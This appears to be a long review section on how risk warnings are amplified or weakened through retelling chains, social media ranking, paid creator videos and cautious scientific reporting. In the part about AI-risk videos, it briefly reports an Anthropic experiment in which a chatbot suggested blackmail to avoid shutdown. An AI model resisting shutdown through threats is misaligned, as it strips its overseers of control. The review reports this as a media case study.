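*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used the method to study how people pass on information about the risks of triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. The researchers took six articles on its benefits and harms from the first page of Google results and gave the first participant three minutes to read each one. They then shut down the computer and brought in a second participant, and the two talked about triclosan for as long as they liked. Then the first participant left, and the second told a third about triclosan in the same way. The team invited twelve people to each of 15 chains, but not everyone turned up. Ten chains had at least ten people, and the analysis covers the first ten in each. The other five chains had between seven and nine.

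The researchers used transcripts of the conversations to track facts and judgements separately. They listed 61 pieces of information, such as a suspected link to cancer in mice, and followed each from speaker to speaker. To track judgements, they labelled every sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. The "signal" of a message was the share of negative sentences among those labelled positive or negative. Participants also marked how dangerous they thought triclosan was, before and after the experiment. None of them knew anything about it beforehand, so the team used their views on chemicals in food and cosmetics as a substitute for their initial views on triclosan.

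Few facts survived the retellings. In one chain that the paper maps in detail, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, the second repeated 13 of them and the last repeated three, all distorted. Across the chains, losses were heaviest in the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per retelling. The harvest example assumed that qualifiers were lost at this rate from the start, so it may have understated the early losses. The chains' messages also grew less alike. On average, 53% of the items in one chain's message were missing from another's at the first position, and 87% were missing at the tenth. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

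As the warning passed from person to person, both positive and negative statements became rarer, but the positive ones disappeared faster. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth speaker made about 24% as many negative statements as the first and 11% as many positive ones. The last listeners therefore heard fewer alarming statements than the first, but also fewer reassuring ones to balance them.

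Speakers slanted the message towards their own opinions. Those who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, while less worried people did the opposite. The correlation was weak, at 0.25, and it used opinions people gave after the conversation, which could already have changed them. Listeners then shifted towards the message they heard, moving about 45% of the way from their prior view by the researchers' estimate.

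The fitted line behind that estimate also has an intercept of −0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taken literally, this means that people became less worried after hearing a message that matched their prior view, and became more worried only if the message was at least 0.31 more negative than that view. The intercept may be a result of the substitute question about chemicals in general. Even so, the experiment's evidence that messages became more negative is stronger than its evidence that people became more afraid.

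### How a small leaning can grow

To find out when retelling amplifies a risk and when it dampens it, Moussaïd and colleagues turned to simulation. In their model, a listener with prior concern *c* hears a message with signal *σ* and adopts a new level of concern:

*c*′ = *c* + *s*(*σ* − *c*)

Here *s* is the influence factor, from 0 (the listener ignores the message) to 1 (the listener adopts it completely). The listener then retells the message with small random changes. The more worried they are, the more likely they are to add a negative statement and drop a positive one. (The printed formula has these the wrong way round, but only this version produces the results in the paper.)

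Suppose a message has ten positive and ten negative statements, so *σ* is 0.5, and the listener's prior concern is 0.65, about the average in the experiment. With *s* at 0.45, the new concern is 0.65 + 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.65), or about 0.58. The balanced message calms the listener slightly. But at 0.58 they are still more likely to add a negative statement than to drop one, so on average they pass on a slightly more negative message than they heard. If everyone in the chain is like this, the message can eventually become more negative than any of them was at the start.

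In the simulations, worried groups amplified a warning and unworried groups dampened it, often even when the original message suggested the opposite. The effect was strongest among like-minded people. A neutral message in a neutral group could become alarming or reassuring by chance. After 50 retellings, most messages were either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, and the original had almost no influence. Moussaïd and colleagues suspected that amplification would be strong in real life, since people often talk to others who agree with them.

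Some of the same researchers later tested whether attitudes become more extreme when like-minded people pass information to each other. In *The echo in flu-vaccination echo chambers*, Giese, Neth and colleagues (2019) screened 1,859 online workers, chose 208 with negative and 221 with positive attitudes to flu vaccination, and placed them in three-person chains, some like-minded and some mixed. According to a summary by the University of Konstanz, participants passed on only information that fitted their views, but attitudes in the like-minded chains did not become more extreme.

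In terms of the model, people still filtered the message, but *s* was close to zero. A message can become one-sided without changing anyone's mind. The results probably differed because people already have firm opinions about flu vaccines, while nobody in the earlier study knew what triclosan was. A warning about an unfamiliar danger may therefore change opinions more as it spreads than one about climate change, about which many people made up their minds long ago.

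Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, partially replicated the original experiment. They gave the same six articles to 141 people and asked each to write a message about triclosan for someone else. People who had been more concerned before reading wrote more negative messages, with a correlation of 0.29. This supports the filtering result with a better measure, because it uses the opinions people held before they read the articles. The influence factor was 0.43 in the control group, close to the original 0.45.

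However, the articles themselves were lopsided, with 36% of statements negative and only 9% positive, a signal of 0.81. In the control group's messages, the averages were 43% and 13%, a signal of about 0.77. By the original study's measure, the first retelling did not amplify the risk.

Participants who had just given a speech and done mental arithmetic in front of two stony-faced interviewers reacted less strongly to the articles. Their concern rose by 11 points out of 100 after reading, compared with 23 in the control group, and their messages were less negative than the control group's. Popovic and colleagues caution that a warning that itself causes the stress might have the opposite effect.

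### Nuclear power and food additives

Some dangers inspire dread, the feeling that they are uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether dread affects how people retell information about a risk. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, for seven chains about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Participants wrote their messages instead of speaking.

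The messages grew more negative along the chain. Overall, 74% of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The rise along the chain was statistically significant for nuclear energy but not for food additives, and Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics. Their results don't establish this, because a direct test found no significant difference between the two topics in how negativity changed along the chain. Perceived danger rose by an average of 13 points out of 100, and this rise didn't differ significantly between the topics either.

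The negativity of the message a person received predicted how negative a message they passed on about three times as strongly as their prior concern did. This suggests that the message matters more, and the person retelling it less, than the triclosan study indicated. People who said they knew more about the subject passed on less negative messages and changed their minds less, though the effect on messages was not statistically significant for nuclear energy.

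Jagiello and Hills split each chain in two at the sixth person to test whether the original documents could correct the message. In one branch, the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message. In the other, they also read the four original documents. The rate of distorted statements was 20% with the documents and 61% without them. The documents also supplied many new statements. But for nuclear energy, the share of negative statements stayed well above its starting level and was not significantly lower than in the branch without the documents. Jagiello and Hills think the fifth person's message led readers to look for the negative facts in the balanced documents.

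If that is right, a link to the original paper could correct what people say about a risk without making them sound less alarmed. But the evidence is slight, because the nuclear energy comparison has only seven messages in each branch, too few to rule out a worthwhile improvement.

### Networks instead of chains

People in a chain hear one version, whereas most people hear several. Pirla (2024), in *A psychological model of collective risk perceptions*, assumes that a person starts from the average of the probabilities their contacts give, then adjusts it according to how much those contacts disagree:

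*SP* = *p* + *αγ*(1 − *p* − *p*^*β*)

*SP* is the person's estimate and *p* is the average of their contacts' estimates. *γ*, the standard deviation of the contacts' estimates, measures how much they disagree. *α* reflects how much this disagreement blurs the person's sense of what is likely. *β* describes the person's outlook. When it is above 1, they give more thought to higher probabilities, and when it is below 1, to lower ones. If the contacts all agree, *γ* is zero and the person adopts the average. If *β* is 1, disagreement pulls the estimate towards 50%.

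To test the rule, Pirla had participants choose between an investment with a known chance of success and one for which they had only the estimates of four imaginary co-workers. Pirla varied the known chance until participants switched, which revealed the probability they assigned to the uncertain investment. The analysis included 357 of the 695 recruits, after excluding those who failed an attention check or made plainly irrational choices, such as picking an investment that was certain to fail. The best-fitting values were 0.674 for *α* and 0.337 for *β*. When the co-workers' estimates average 80%, the fitted rule gives 78% if they nearly agree and 68% if they disagree widely. The average alone predicted participants' estimates nearly as well as the full rule, with a typical error of 0.134 compared with 0.124.

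Suppose this rule applies to warnings, and someone's friends put the chance of the harvest failure at 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With the estimated *α* and a neutral *β* of 1, that person would arrive at about 15%. Disagreement makes an unlikely catastrophe seem more likely and a probable one less likely. Kasperson and colleagues thought that public disputes between experts increase fear, but in this model they would do so only for risks that people consider improbable. The fitted *β* should not be applied to warnings, because it was estimated for a hoped-for profit, and attitudes to uncertainty vary with its source.

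Pirla also simulated groups of 16 people, one of whom knew the true probability and never changed their estimate. When everyone heard everyone else, that estimate was only one of the 15 each other person heard. When each person heard only four neighbours, the group's estimates changed more slowly but ended up closer to the truth. Random errors in what people heard made the group less accurate. Nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe decades away, so a real group would have no such member.

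In other network experiments, reassurance has spread better than alarm. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals about a possible disaster. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when a disaster was coming. In a later experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, people played several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but true warnings spread further in later rounds because players had learned from experience. People who hear about a long-horizon risk get no practice rounds, so they may behave more like first-round players.

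### Chains of language models

Chatbots increasingly summarise text that other models wrote. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT-3 material from five earlier experiments with people and had it summarise its own summaries. It favoured the same kinds of content as people had. It kept more of the bad events than the good ones in a story about a flight to Australia, and more of the safety problems with a running shoe than the neutral facts about it. When a story left details ambiguous, such as whether a man was helping an old woman with her bag or stealing it, the model mostly chose the negative interpretation. Most of the change happened in the first summary.

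However, counting which details survive may exaggerate this bias. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, 1,068 people rated the emotion of whole retellings, including what the retellers had added. Emotion stayed stable in both human and ChatGPT chains. Retellers may keep the negative details but invent others that balance them.

A newer model behaved differently. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100 successive copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each told to share the important parts. About nine of 26 details in a news story about library renovations survived. The name of the city always survived, but half the hedged statements disappeared after one step. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners, written to range from very tentative to absolutely sure, started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness and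 all ended near 4.4, so the tentative texts became more assertive and the confident ones less.

Emotion changed in the same way. The intensity of the most excited announcement of a new job fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. An anxious version still read as anxious in 96% of chains. People who read the final texts found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts. If warnings follow the same pattern, very tentative warnings would become firmer and apocalyptic ones calmer, and readers would be inclined to trust both.

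ChatGPT-3 favored bad news, as people do, while chains of Gemini made both positive and negative text more neutral. These results are unlikely to hold for language models in general, because *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game (2024)* reports that changes in a text's positivity, toxicity and difficulty depend on the model, its size and its instructions. Neither experiment used a warning about catastrophe.

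### From the laboratory to ordinary conversation

The basic preference for bad news has support well beyond studies of risk. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a review, lists it among the established results of chain experiments with written stories. The evidence on risk is much thinner and comes mainly from 15 chains on triclosan and 14 on nuclear energy and food additives. Jagiello and Hills analysed their 154 messages largely as if they were independent, although most participants were responding to the message before theirs. This makes the results look more precise than they are. *The PIMMUR Principles (2025)*, which includes a telephone game between language models, uses a statistical model that accounts for this dependence. Larger human samples are feasible too. *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes an experiment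 with 1,080 people in 360 short chains.

A more basic difficulty is that participants talk about a risk because a researcher tells them to. *Making sense of risk together* (Perlstein, 2026) studied when people in the Netherlands choose to talk about risks. They preferred to talk with family and close friends. They said they wanted to exchange information, but the real conversations they described were more often about finding support, voicing worries or working out together what to think, and information usually came up along the way. Epidemics, climate change and pollution in particular led people to look for a shared interpretation.

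Friends share a history and often a point of view, so they may filter a warning more than strangers in a laboratory do, or correct each other more freely. Perlstein's review of earlier research suggests that they filter more, since talk seems to strengthen the attitudes people already hold. Outside the laboratory, most people who hear a warning can also choose not to mention it. A chain experiment requires every participant to pass the message on, so it cannot detect the attenuation that occurs when nobody brings the subject up. Perlstein avoided staged conversations because they would be unrealistic and used surveys instead, which cannot establish cause and effect as an experiment can.

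Participants in most chains also cannot check the source, whereas outside the experiments anyone with a phone can look up a claim. The sixth-position test comes closest to allowing such a check, but it required participants to read the originals, which few people who receive a real warning do.

None of the human chains carried a warning about a distant risk with a probability and a range of dates. Triclosan was already in people's bathrooms, and a nuclear accident could happen at any time. The researchers also measured whether statements were positive or negative, which indicates amplification but not exaggeration. For example, a speaker who drops the qualifier "in one model" exaggerates the warning without making it more negative on this measure.

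One of the nuclear documents could be used to test for exaggeration. It reported that girls exposed as infants in the worst-affected areas around Fukushima faced a 70% higher risk of thyroid cancer, a rise in lifetime risk from 0.75% to 1.25%. Jagiello and Hills do not report how many people repeated the 70% figure but left out the two lifetime risks. Recoding their 77 messages about nuclear energy for that one claim would take little work and would give a first measurement of whether, and how often, ordinary people exaggerate when they pass a warning on.

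## Data on what people click, share and are shown

Unlike participants in a transmission chain, who have to pass the message on, users of a social platform choose what to open and repeat, and the platform records their choices. Those records combine three kinds of selection. People click on a headline privately, out of curiosity. They share a post in front of friends and strangers, who may judge them for it. Before they can do either, the platform's software selects which posts to show them, usually through engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely users are to click, reply or share. A warning can do well in one kind of selection and badly in another, so a high view count has several possible causes.

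### Clicks on headlines

The largest experiments on clicking come from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that pioneered clickbait and at its peak reached more people than The New York Times. Its editors often had to write 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and counted the clicks.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed trials that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015 (*Negativity drives online news consumption*, 2023). In 12,448 of these trials, the site had compared at least two headlines for the same story, for a total of 53,699 headlines. Visitors saw these headlines about 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times. Software counted the positive and negative words in each headline, using a standard dictionary of such words.

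For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise clicks from 139 to about 142 per 10,000 viewings.

Rewriting the whole headline could make far more difference. One headline about rape in the workplace had a click rate of 0.92%, while another for the same story, which appealed to readers' support for the troops, had 0.21%. The study is limited because Upworthy randomised whole headlines, and editors chose the words in them. Headlines with more negative words may also have been more specific or more dramatic, and the analysis adjusted for little beyond length, reading difficulty and the age of the site.

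Headlines with more fear words got slightly fewer clicks, the opposite of what Robertson and colleagues had predicted. Headlines with more sad words got slightly more, and the result for anger was inconclusive. If this applies to warnings about catastrophic risk, a frightening headline could attract fewer readers than a sad one. It may not apply, because the stories were mostly about subjects such as entertainment, parenting, women's rights and government, and the most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". The effect of negative words also varied by topic and was strongest for government and the economy.

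Longer Upworthy headlines drew more clicks. Per standard deviation, length had more than twice the effect of negative words. Cutting "if emissions stay high" from a headline may therefore gain no clicks, although nobody coded the Upworthy headlines for qualifiers.

Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) later analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* and found that words about group identity also attract clicks, adding to the effect of negativity. Upworthy's click rates fell steeply over the period, and Robertson and colleagues think this may be because the headlines were no longer a novelty.

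### What people pass on

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the best-known study of sharing, examines stories on Twitter (now X) from 2006 to 2017 that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. It traces about 126,000 cascades, each an unbroken series of retweets starting from one post. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers adjusted for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts sped up both kinds equally, so the difference came from human users.

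To look for a reason, Vosoughi and colleagues compared the stories with a sample of the tweets that people had seen in the 60 days before sharing a story. The false stories were less like those earlier tweets, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers do not claim that this novelty causes retweets. However, a larger proportion of true stories had more than 1,000 separate cascades, and a true story can reach many people through many small cascades.

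The 70% figure doesn't carry over to exaggerated warnings, because fact-checkers cannot yet rate a forecast about later decades as true or false. Novelty may be more relevant. If so, a version of a warning without qualifiers could spread further because it seems newer than a hedged one, and a sound warning that scientists have repeated for thirty years would spread less.

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion", in tweets about climate change, gun control and same-sex marriage. Each such word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion. The theory behind it, as summarised in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, is that moral language signals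 which group a person belongs to and emotional language motivates people to share.

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) disputed the finding that tweets with moral-emotional words are shared more. They reproduced the original results from the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Before adjustment for other features of the tweets, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six, and one of those two effects disappeared after adjustment.

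| Tweets or studies | Number of posts | Change in sharing per moral-emotional word |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, original data | 235,548 | +24% |
| Gun control, original data | 48,394 | +19% |
| Same-sex marriage, original data | 29,060 | +17% |
| Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election | 39,068 | +27% |
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +1% (not significant) |
| Direct replication, 2025 | 849,266 | +15% |
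| 27 studies pooled, 2025 | 4,821,006 | +12% |

Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd rival theory, that people share tweets because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words in five of the six. With so many tweets, almost any feature can show a statistically significant correlation with sharing, and adjusting for different features can reverse the result.

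In reply, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran a large preregistered replication and pooled every available study in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They found that each moral-emotional word was associated with a 12% increase in sharing (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). This answers the complaint that the correlation is inconsistent, since it exists on average, though it is smaller than the original study suggested. It is weaker evidence that the words cause the sharing, because a correlation can recur without being causal, as the one for the letters X, Y and Z did in new data. People who write moral and emotional tweets may, for example, have followers who share more of everything.

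The climate figure is the most relevant of these results to catastrophic risk. But the method counts words regardless of who is angry at whom, so a tweet accusing scientists of scaremongering could add to the effect just as a tweet accusing an oil company of killing people could. Political hostility may explain much of the sharing. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared, and that this effect was much stronger than the effect of emotional language. When a danger divides the parties, as climate change does in the United States, people may share a warning mainly because it embarrasses the other side.

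The same words also affect clicking and sharing differently. In the Upworthy trials, moral words lowered the click rate and weakened the effect of negative words. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click to satisfy themselves but share with their reputation and their group in mind. If so, a moral accusation against an oil company could spread widely among people who never open the article.

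*Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites research in which positive posts were more popular than negative ones, although the negative ones spread faster. Even when negative language predicts more sharing, the effect can be tiny. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter After Both Positive and Negative Political Situations* reports that among tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, negative language predicted retweets and positive language did not. The coefficient for negative language was only 0.008, which researchers could detect because they had hundreds of thousands of tweets.

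### What ranking puts in front of people

To measure what ranking adds, researchers need to know what people would have seen without it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking software chose for each person, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

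The ranked tweets expressed more anxiety than unranked ones, by 0.23 standard deviations, and more anger, by 0.47. If ratings follow a bell curve, a ranked tweet would express more anxiety than an unranked one in about 56% of random pairings. The ranked tweets also made readers feel more anxious, by 0.12 standard deviations, and happier by the same amount. So the software favoured several kinds of emotion, and anger most of all, especially in political tweets.

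Overall, participants said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the others, but among political tweets they wanted to see the ranked ones less. Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's tweets by these stated preferences. The resulting lists contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the ranked ones, and fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. A feed built on stated preferences might therefore spare people some anxiety but also hide unwelcome warnings from their opponents.

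Ranking software can amplify small differences in what people click. Suppose a platform shows a headline to one group of users, then sizes the next group in proportion to the click rate. A version with one extra negative word would gain 2.3% on the original each round, so after ten rounds its audience would be about a quarter larger. Real ranking systems combine many signals, but this simplified example shows why a 2.3% effect may matter more on a platform than in a newspaper.

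Comparing a ranked feed with recent posts from followed accounts may also understate the effect of ranking, because ranking changes whom people follow. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one began to follow more conservative activists. Afterwards, a chronological feed would have shown them 28% more posts from such activists than it showed people who had never switched.

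The ranked feed also changed whose posts people saw. News organisations supplied about 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%. In the harvest example, the newsroom's version kept the 10% figure and the campaign group's version dropped it. If real warnings follow the same pattern, a feed like this one would show more people the version without a probability, even if nobody changed the text any further. Gauthier and colleagues studied politics in general and did not compare how different accounts described the same risk.

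X's feed ranking tended to promote posts that clashed with the values users said they held, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. They asked 715 US users about their values in autumn 2024 and used software to label the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed. The values in those posts broadly matched the users' own, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for the values that ranking promoted.

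Epstein and colleagues think arguments between users may be the reason. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them, and X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replying angrily to a post would then lead X to show the user more posts like it. The researchers have not tested this explanation experimentally, and in a replication the ranking slightly matched Republicans' values instead of clashing with them.

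Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranking slightly promoted posts about the security of society and slightly demoted posts about protecting nature or caring for all people. A climate warning about threatened food supplies might therefore reach slightly more people on X than one about vanishing forests. The researchers did not study warnings specifically.

Each of these studies describes one platform at one time, and companies can change their software without telling anyone. TikTok needs separate study because its software recommends nearly everything in the main feed. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with dummy accounts that first watched either Democratic or Republican videos. They collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks and found that the two sets of accounts got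 systematically different mixes of partisan content. Researchers could use the same method to study catastrophic risk by having some dummy accounts watch a few videos about AI or climate disaster, then counting how many more the app offered.

### Who pays for videos about AI risk

AI campaigners have begun to pay for online attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, for about a dozen experienced creators, some of whom had made videos about climate change or romance novels. During the fellowship, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society, a topic that included job losses as well as catastrophe.

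ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk, paid established YouTube channels to carry its message. The videos on its own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that also campaigns about AI, had funded 30 media projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. It requires creators to disclose its support, and its examples of work it might fund include explainers on AI safety and a short series on jobs.

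The gap between 8,000 views and 1.6 million mostly reflects the audience that ControlAI paid to reach. The gap is weak evidence that people sought out the warning, since viewers of a popular channel may watch whatever it publishes next. The figures also come largely from organisations and creators who have reason to mention their successes. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reported in *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* that one video it had advised on passed 4 million views. CeSIA's request for funding to pay one person to do more of this work raised nothing.

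Not all funded creators believe the most frightening warnings about AI. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told reporters that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the funded videos don't always discuss the worst forecasts, and that some cover how fast AI is improving or how existing systems have misbehaved.

Some of these videos are a new way for research papers to reach the public. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days*, a list of people working in the field, includes the group Explainable AI, which pairs creators with AI organisations that want a wider audience for their research. It had run campaigns for papers by ControlAI, CAIS and the testing organisation Apollo Research. This is close to the work of a university press office. Researchers could compare the videos with the papers claim by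 claim, as Sumner and colleagues did with press releases.

In one case, Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot built by the AI company Anthropic suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Because the new word had a basis in the paper, the change may have shifted the emphasis more than it exaggerated the findings. But it put a minor detail of the research in the title, which is all that most people would see.

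Spartz's experience seems to contradict the Upworthy result on fear words, but it is a single before-and-after comparison. YouTube's software might have promoted the video later anyway, and creators seldom report frightening titles that failed. A trial that showed each title to randomly chosen viewers at the same time would separate the effect of the word from the effect of YouTube's ranking.

A dramatic warning can keep some of its qualifiers. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI research nonprofit Palisade Research, told the Berkeley creators that technical terms meant nothing to outsiders. He tries out his message on strangers in bars and airports, and gets their attention with "I think we might all die." That sentence has no date, condition or evidence, but it does include the qualifiers "I think" and "might."

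### Why engagement is a poor measure of alarm

Shares and clicks don't show how people felt about a story. Someone could share the harvest story because it frightened them, because they found it ridiculous or because they wanted to correct it, and the platform would count the share the same way. Robertson and colleagues point out that a preference for negative headlines does not mean that people felt worse while reading them. For the same reason, the view count of the resignation post that went viral in September 2026 is not a reliable measure of public fear.

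Reading the replies helps because a person can usually tell mockery from fear, but people who reply are unusual. Epstein and colleagues recorded 31,536 post views by 1,023 people over 24 hours, but could analyse only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 of those people. Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring alarm by asking readers how each tweet made them feel. However, a tweet can make someone anxious about an exam or an election, and momentary anxiety is different from a lasting belief that a catastrophe is likely. Measuring that belief takes other experiments.

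Data on clicks and shares miss most people who see a warning online. At Upworthy's average rate, about 986 of every 1,000 headline views ended without a click. Some of those visitors will have read and believed a warning such as "harvests could fail on three continents" without clicking on it.

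## Studies of how warnings are played down

The people and institutions that pass on scientific warnings exaggerate some and weaken others. A panel of scientists may publish the milder of two defensible estimates, and a reporter may then give one doubter the same weight as hundreds of researchers. Most research on this weakening, or attenuation, concerns climate change, partly because climate forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

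### Caution among scientists

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that scientists more often understate climate change than exaggerate it, although critics often accuse them of exaggerating to win attention and funding. Brysse and colleagues reasoned that scientists prize restraint and distrust emotion, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an unremarkable one. They called this "erring on the side of least drama". Much of their evidence comes from published comparisons between outcomes and the forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

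| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 1990: temperature and sea level | Both rose less than its central forecasts | Too dramatic |
| NASA, 1992: a severe Arctic ozone hole could open that spring | No hole that year, but one in 2011 | Too dramatic |
| IPCC, 2001: sea level rises by less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too mild |
| IPCC, 2001: a range for temperature | 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | None |
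| IPCC, 2007: summer sea ice in the Arctic | A record low in 2007, well below the worst case | Too mild |

Sea level is the strongest case, and the IPCC's 2007 report shows how caution can affect an estimate. By then, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models had simulated. The panel considered offering several rough estimates of the extra ice loss, or presenting its figure as a probable lower bound. Instead, it assumed the ice would keep flowing at about its current rate, which gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, and explained in the text what it had left out. Individual scientists soon produced estimates as high as two metres.

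A journalist who printed "up to 59 centimetres" without the caveat would make this warning sound milder by presenting an incomplete estimate as the worst case. Several of the scientists involved told interviewers that the range was the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be true, and nobody can yet check the forecast for 2100.

The 1992 ozone warning was an over-prediction, so only its aftermath supports the theory. NASA scientists had found high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, a sign that severe ozone loss could follow when sunlight returned, but the late winter was warmer than expected. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another release until it had "a complete story to tell". Many ozone researchers later worked on IPCC reports. One of them, Neil Harris, told Brysse that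 each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the published ones. If so, scientists had weakened the climate warnings before any press office saw them.

Brysse and colleagues concede that they have few cases. The sample may also be skewed, because researchers have more reason to re-examine forecasts that later observations exceeded. Some of the comparisons share data, so the same error in sea-level forecasts is counted more than once. A forecast can also be too low for reasons unrelated to scientists' temperament, since a model that lacks fast ice flow will underestimate melting whoever runs it.

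Brysse and colleagues reply that a simple fear of being wrong would not push errors in one direction. They also point to the geologists who resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, although no industry had a stake in the answer. This makes it plausible that scientists are professionally inclined to prefer undramatic explanations. But readers can't work out from this how much to raise any particular forecast, and raising every forecast would have made the 1990 ones less accurate.

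### False balance in newsrooms

A reporter on deadline who can't judge a technical claim can quote someone on each side. This works well for a dispute over taxes, but in science it can produce false balance, coverage that gives a minority scientific view the same weight as the prevailing one.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the Los Angeles Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and The New York Times. Of the 340 that dealt with whether people were causing the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and natural variation. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% stressed doubts about the human contribution. In 1988 and 1989, most articles had stressed human causes. Balanced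 coverage became common in 1990, around the time government officials overtook scientists as the most quoted sources.

Interpreting the 53% figure depends on when scientists reached a consensus, and researchers disagree about the date. The economist Shapiro says the IPCC's 1990 report established agreement that people were at least partly responsible for the warming. Brysse and colleagues describe the 1995 report as the first to attribute the warming definitively to people. A balanced article from 1991 is therefore easier to defend than one from 2001.

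Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78% of articles about what to do gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent courses of action. They treated this as another departure from scientific opinion, which in their account favoured immediate and mandatory measures. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that false balance existed but objects that the paper confuses scientific findings with judgements about what people ought to do about them. The objection is sound, because climate research cannot settle who should pay for cutting emissions, and a newspaper that reports several opinions on that question has not misreported the science. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which Boykoff and Boykoff name as an industry lobby group, went further. Its *Journalistic Balancing Act?* accuses them of making a case for censorship, but that accusation does not refute the 53% figure.

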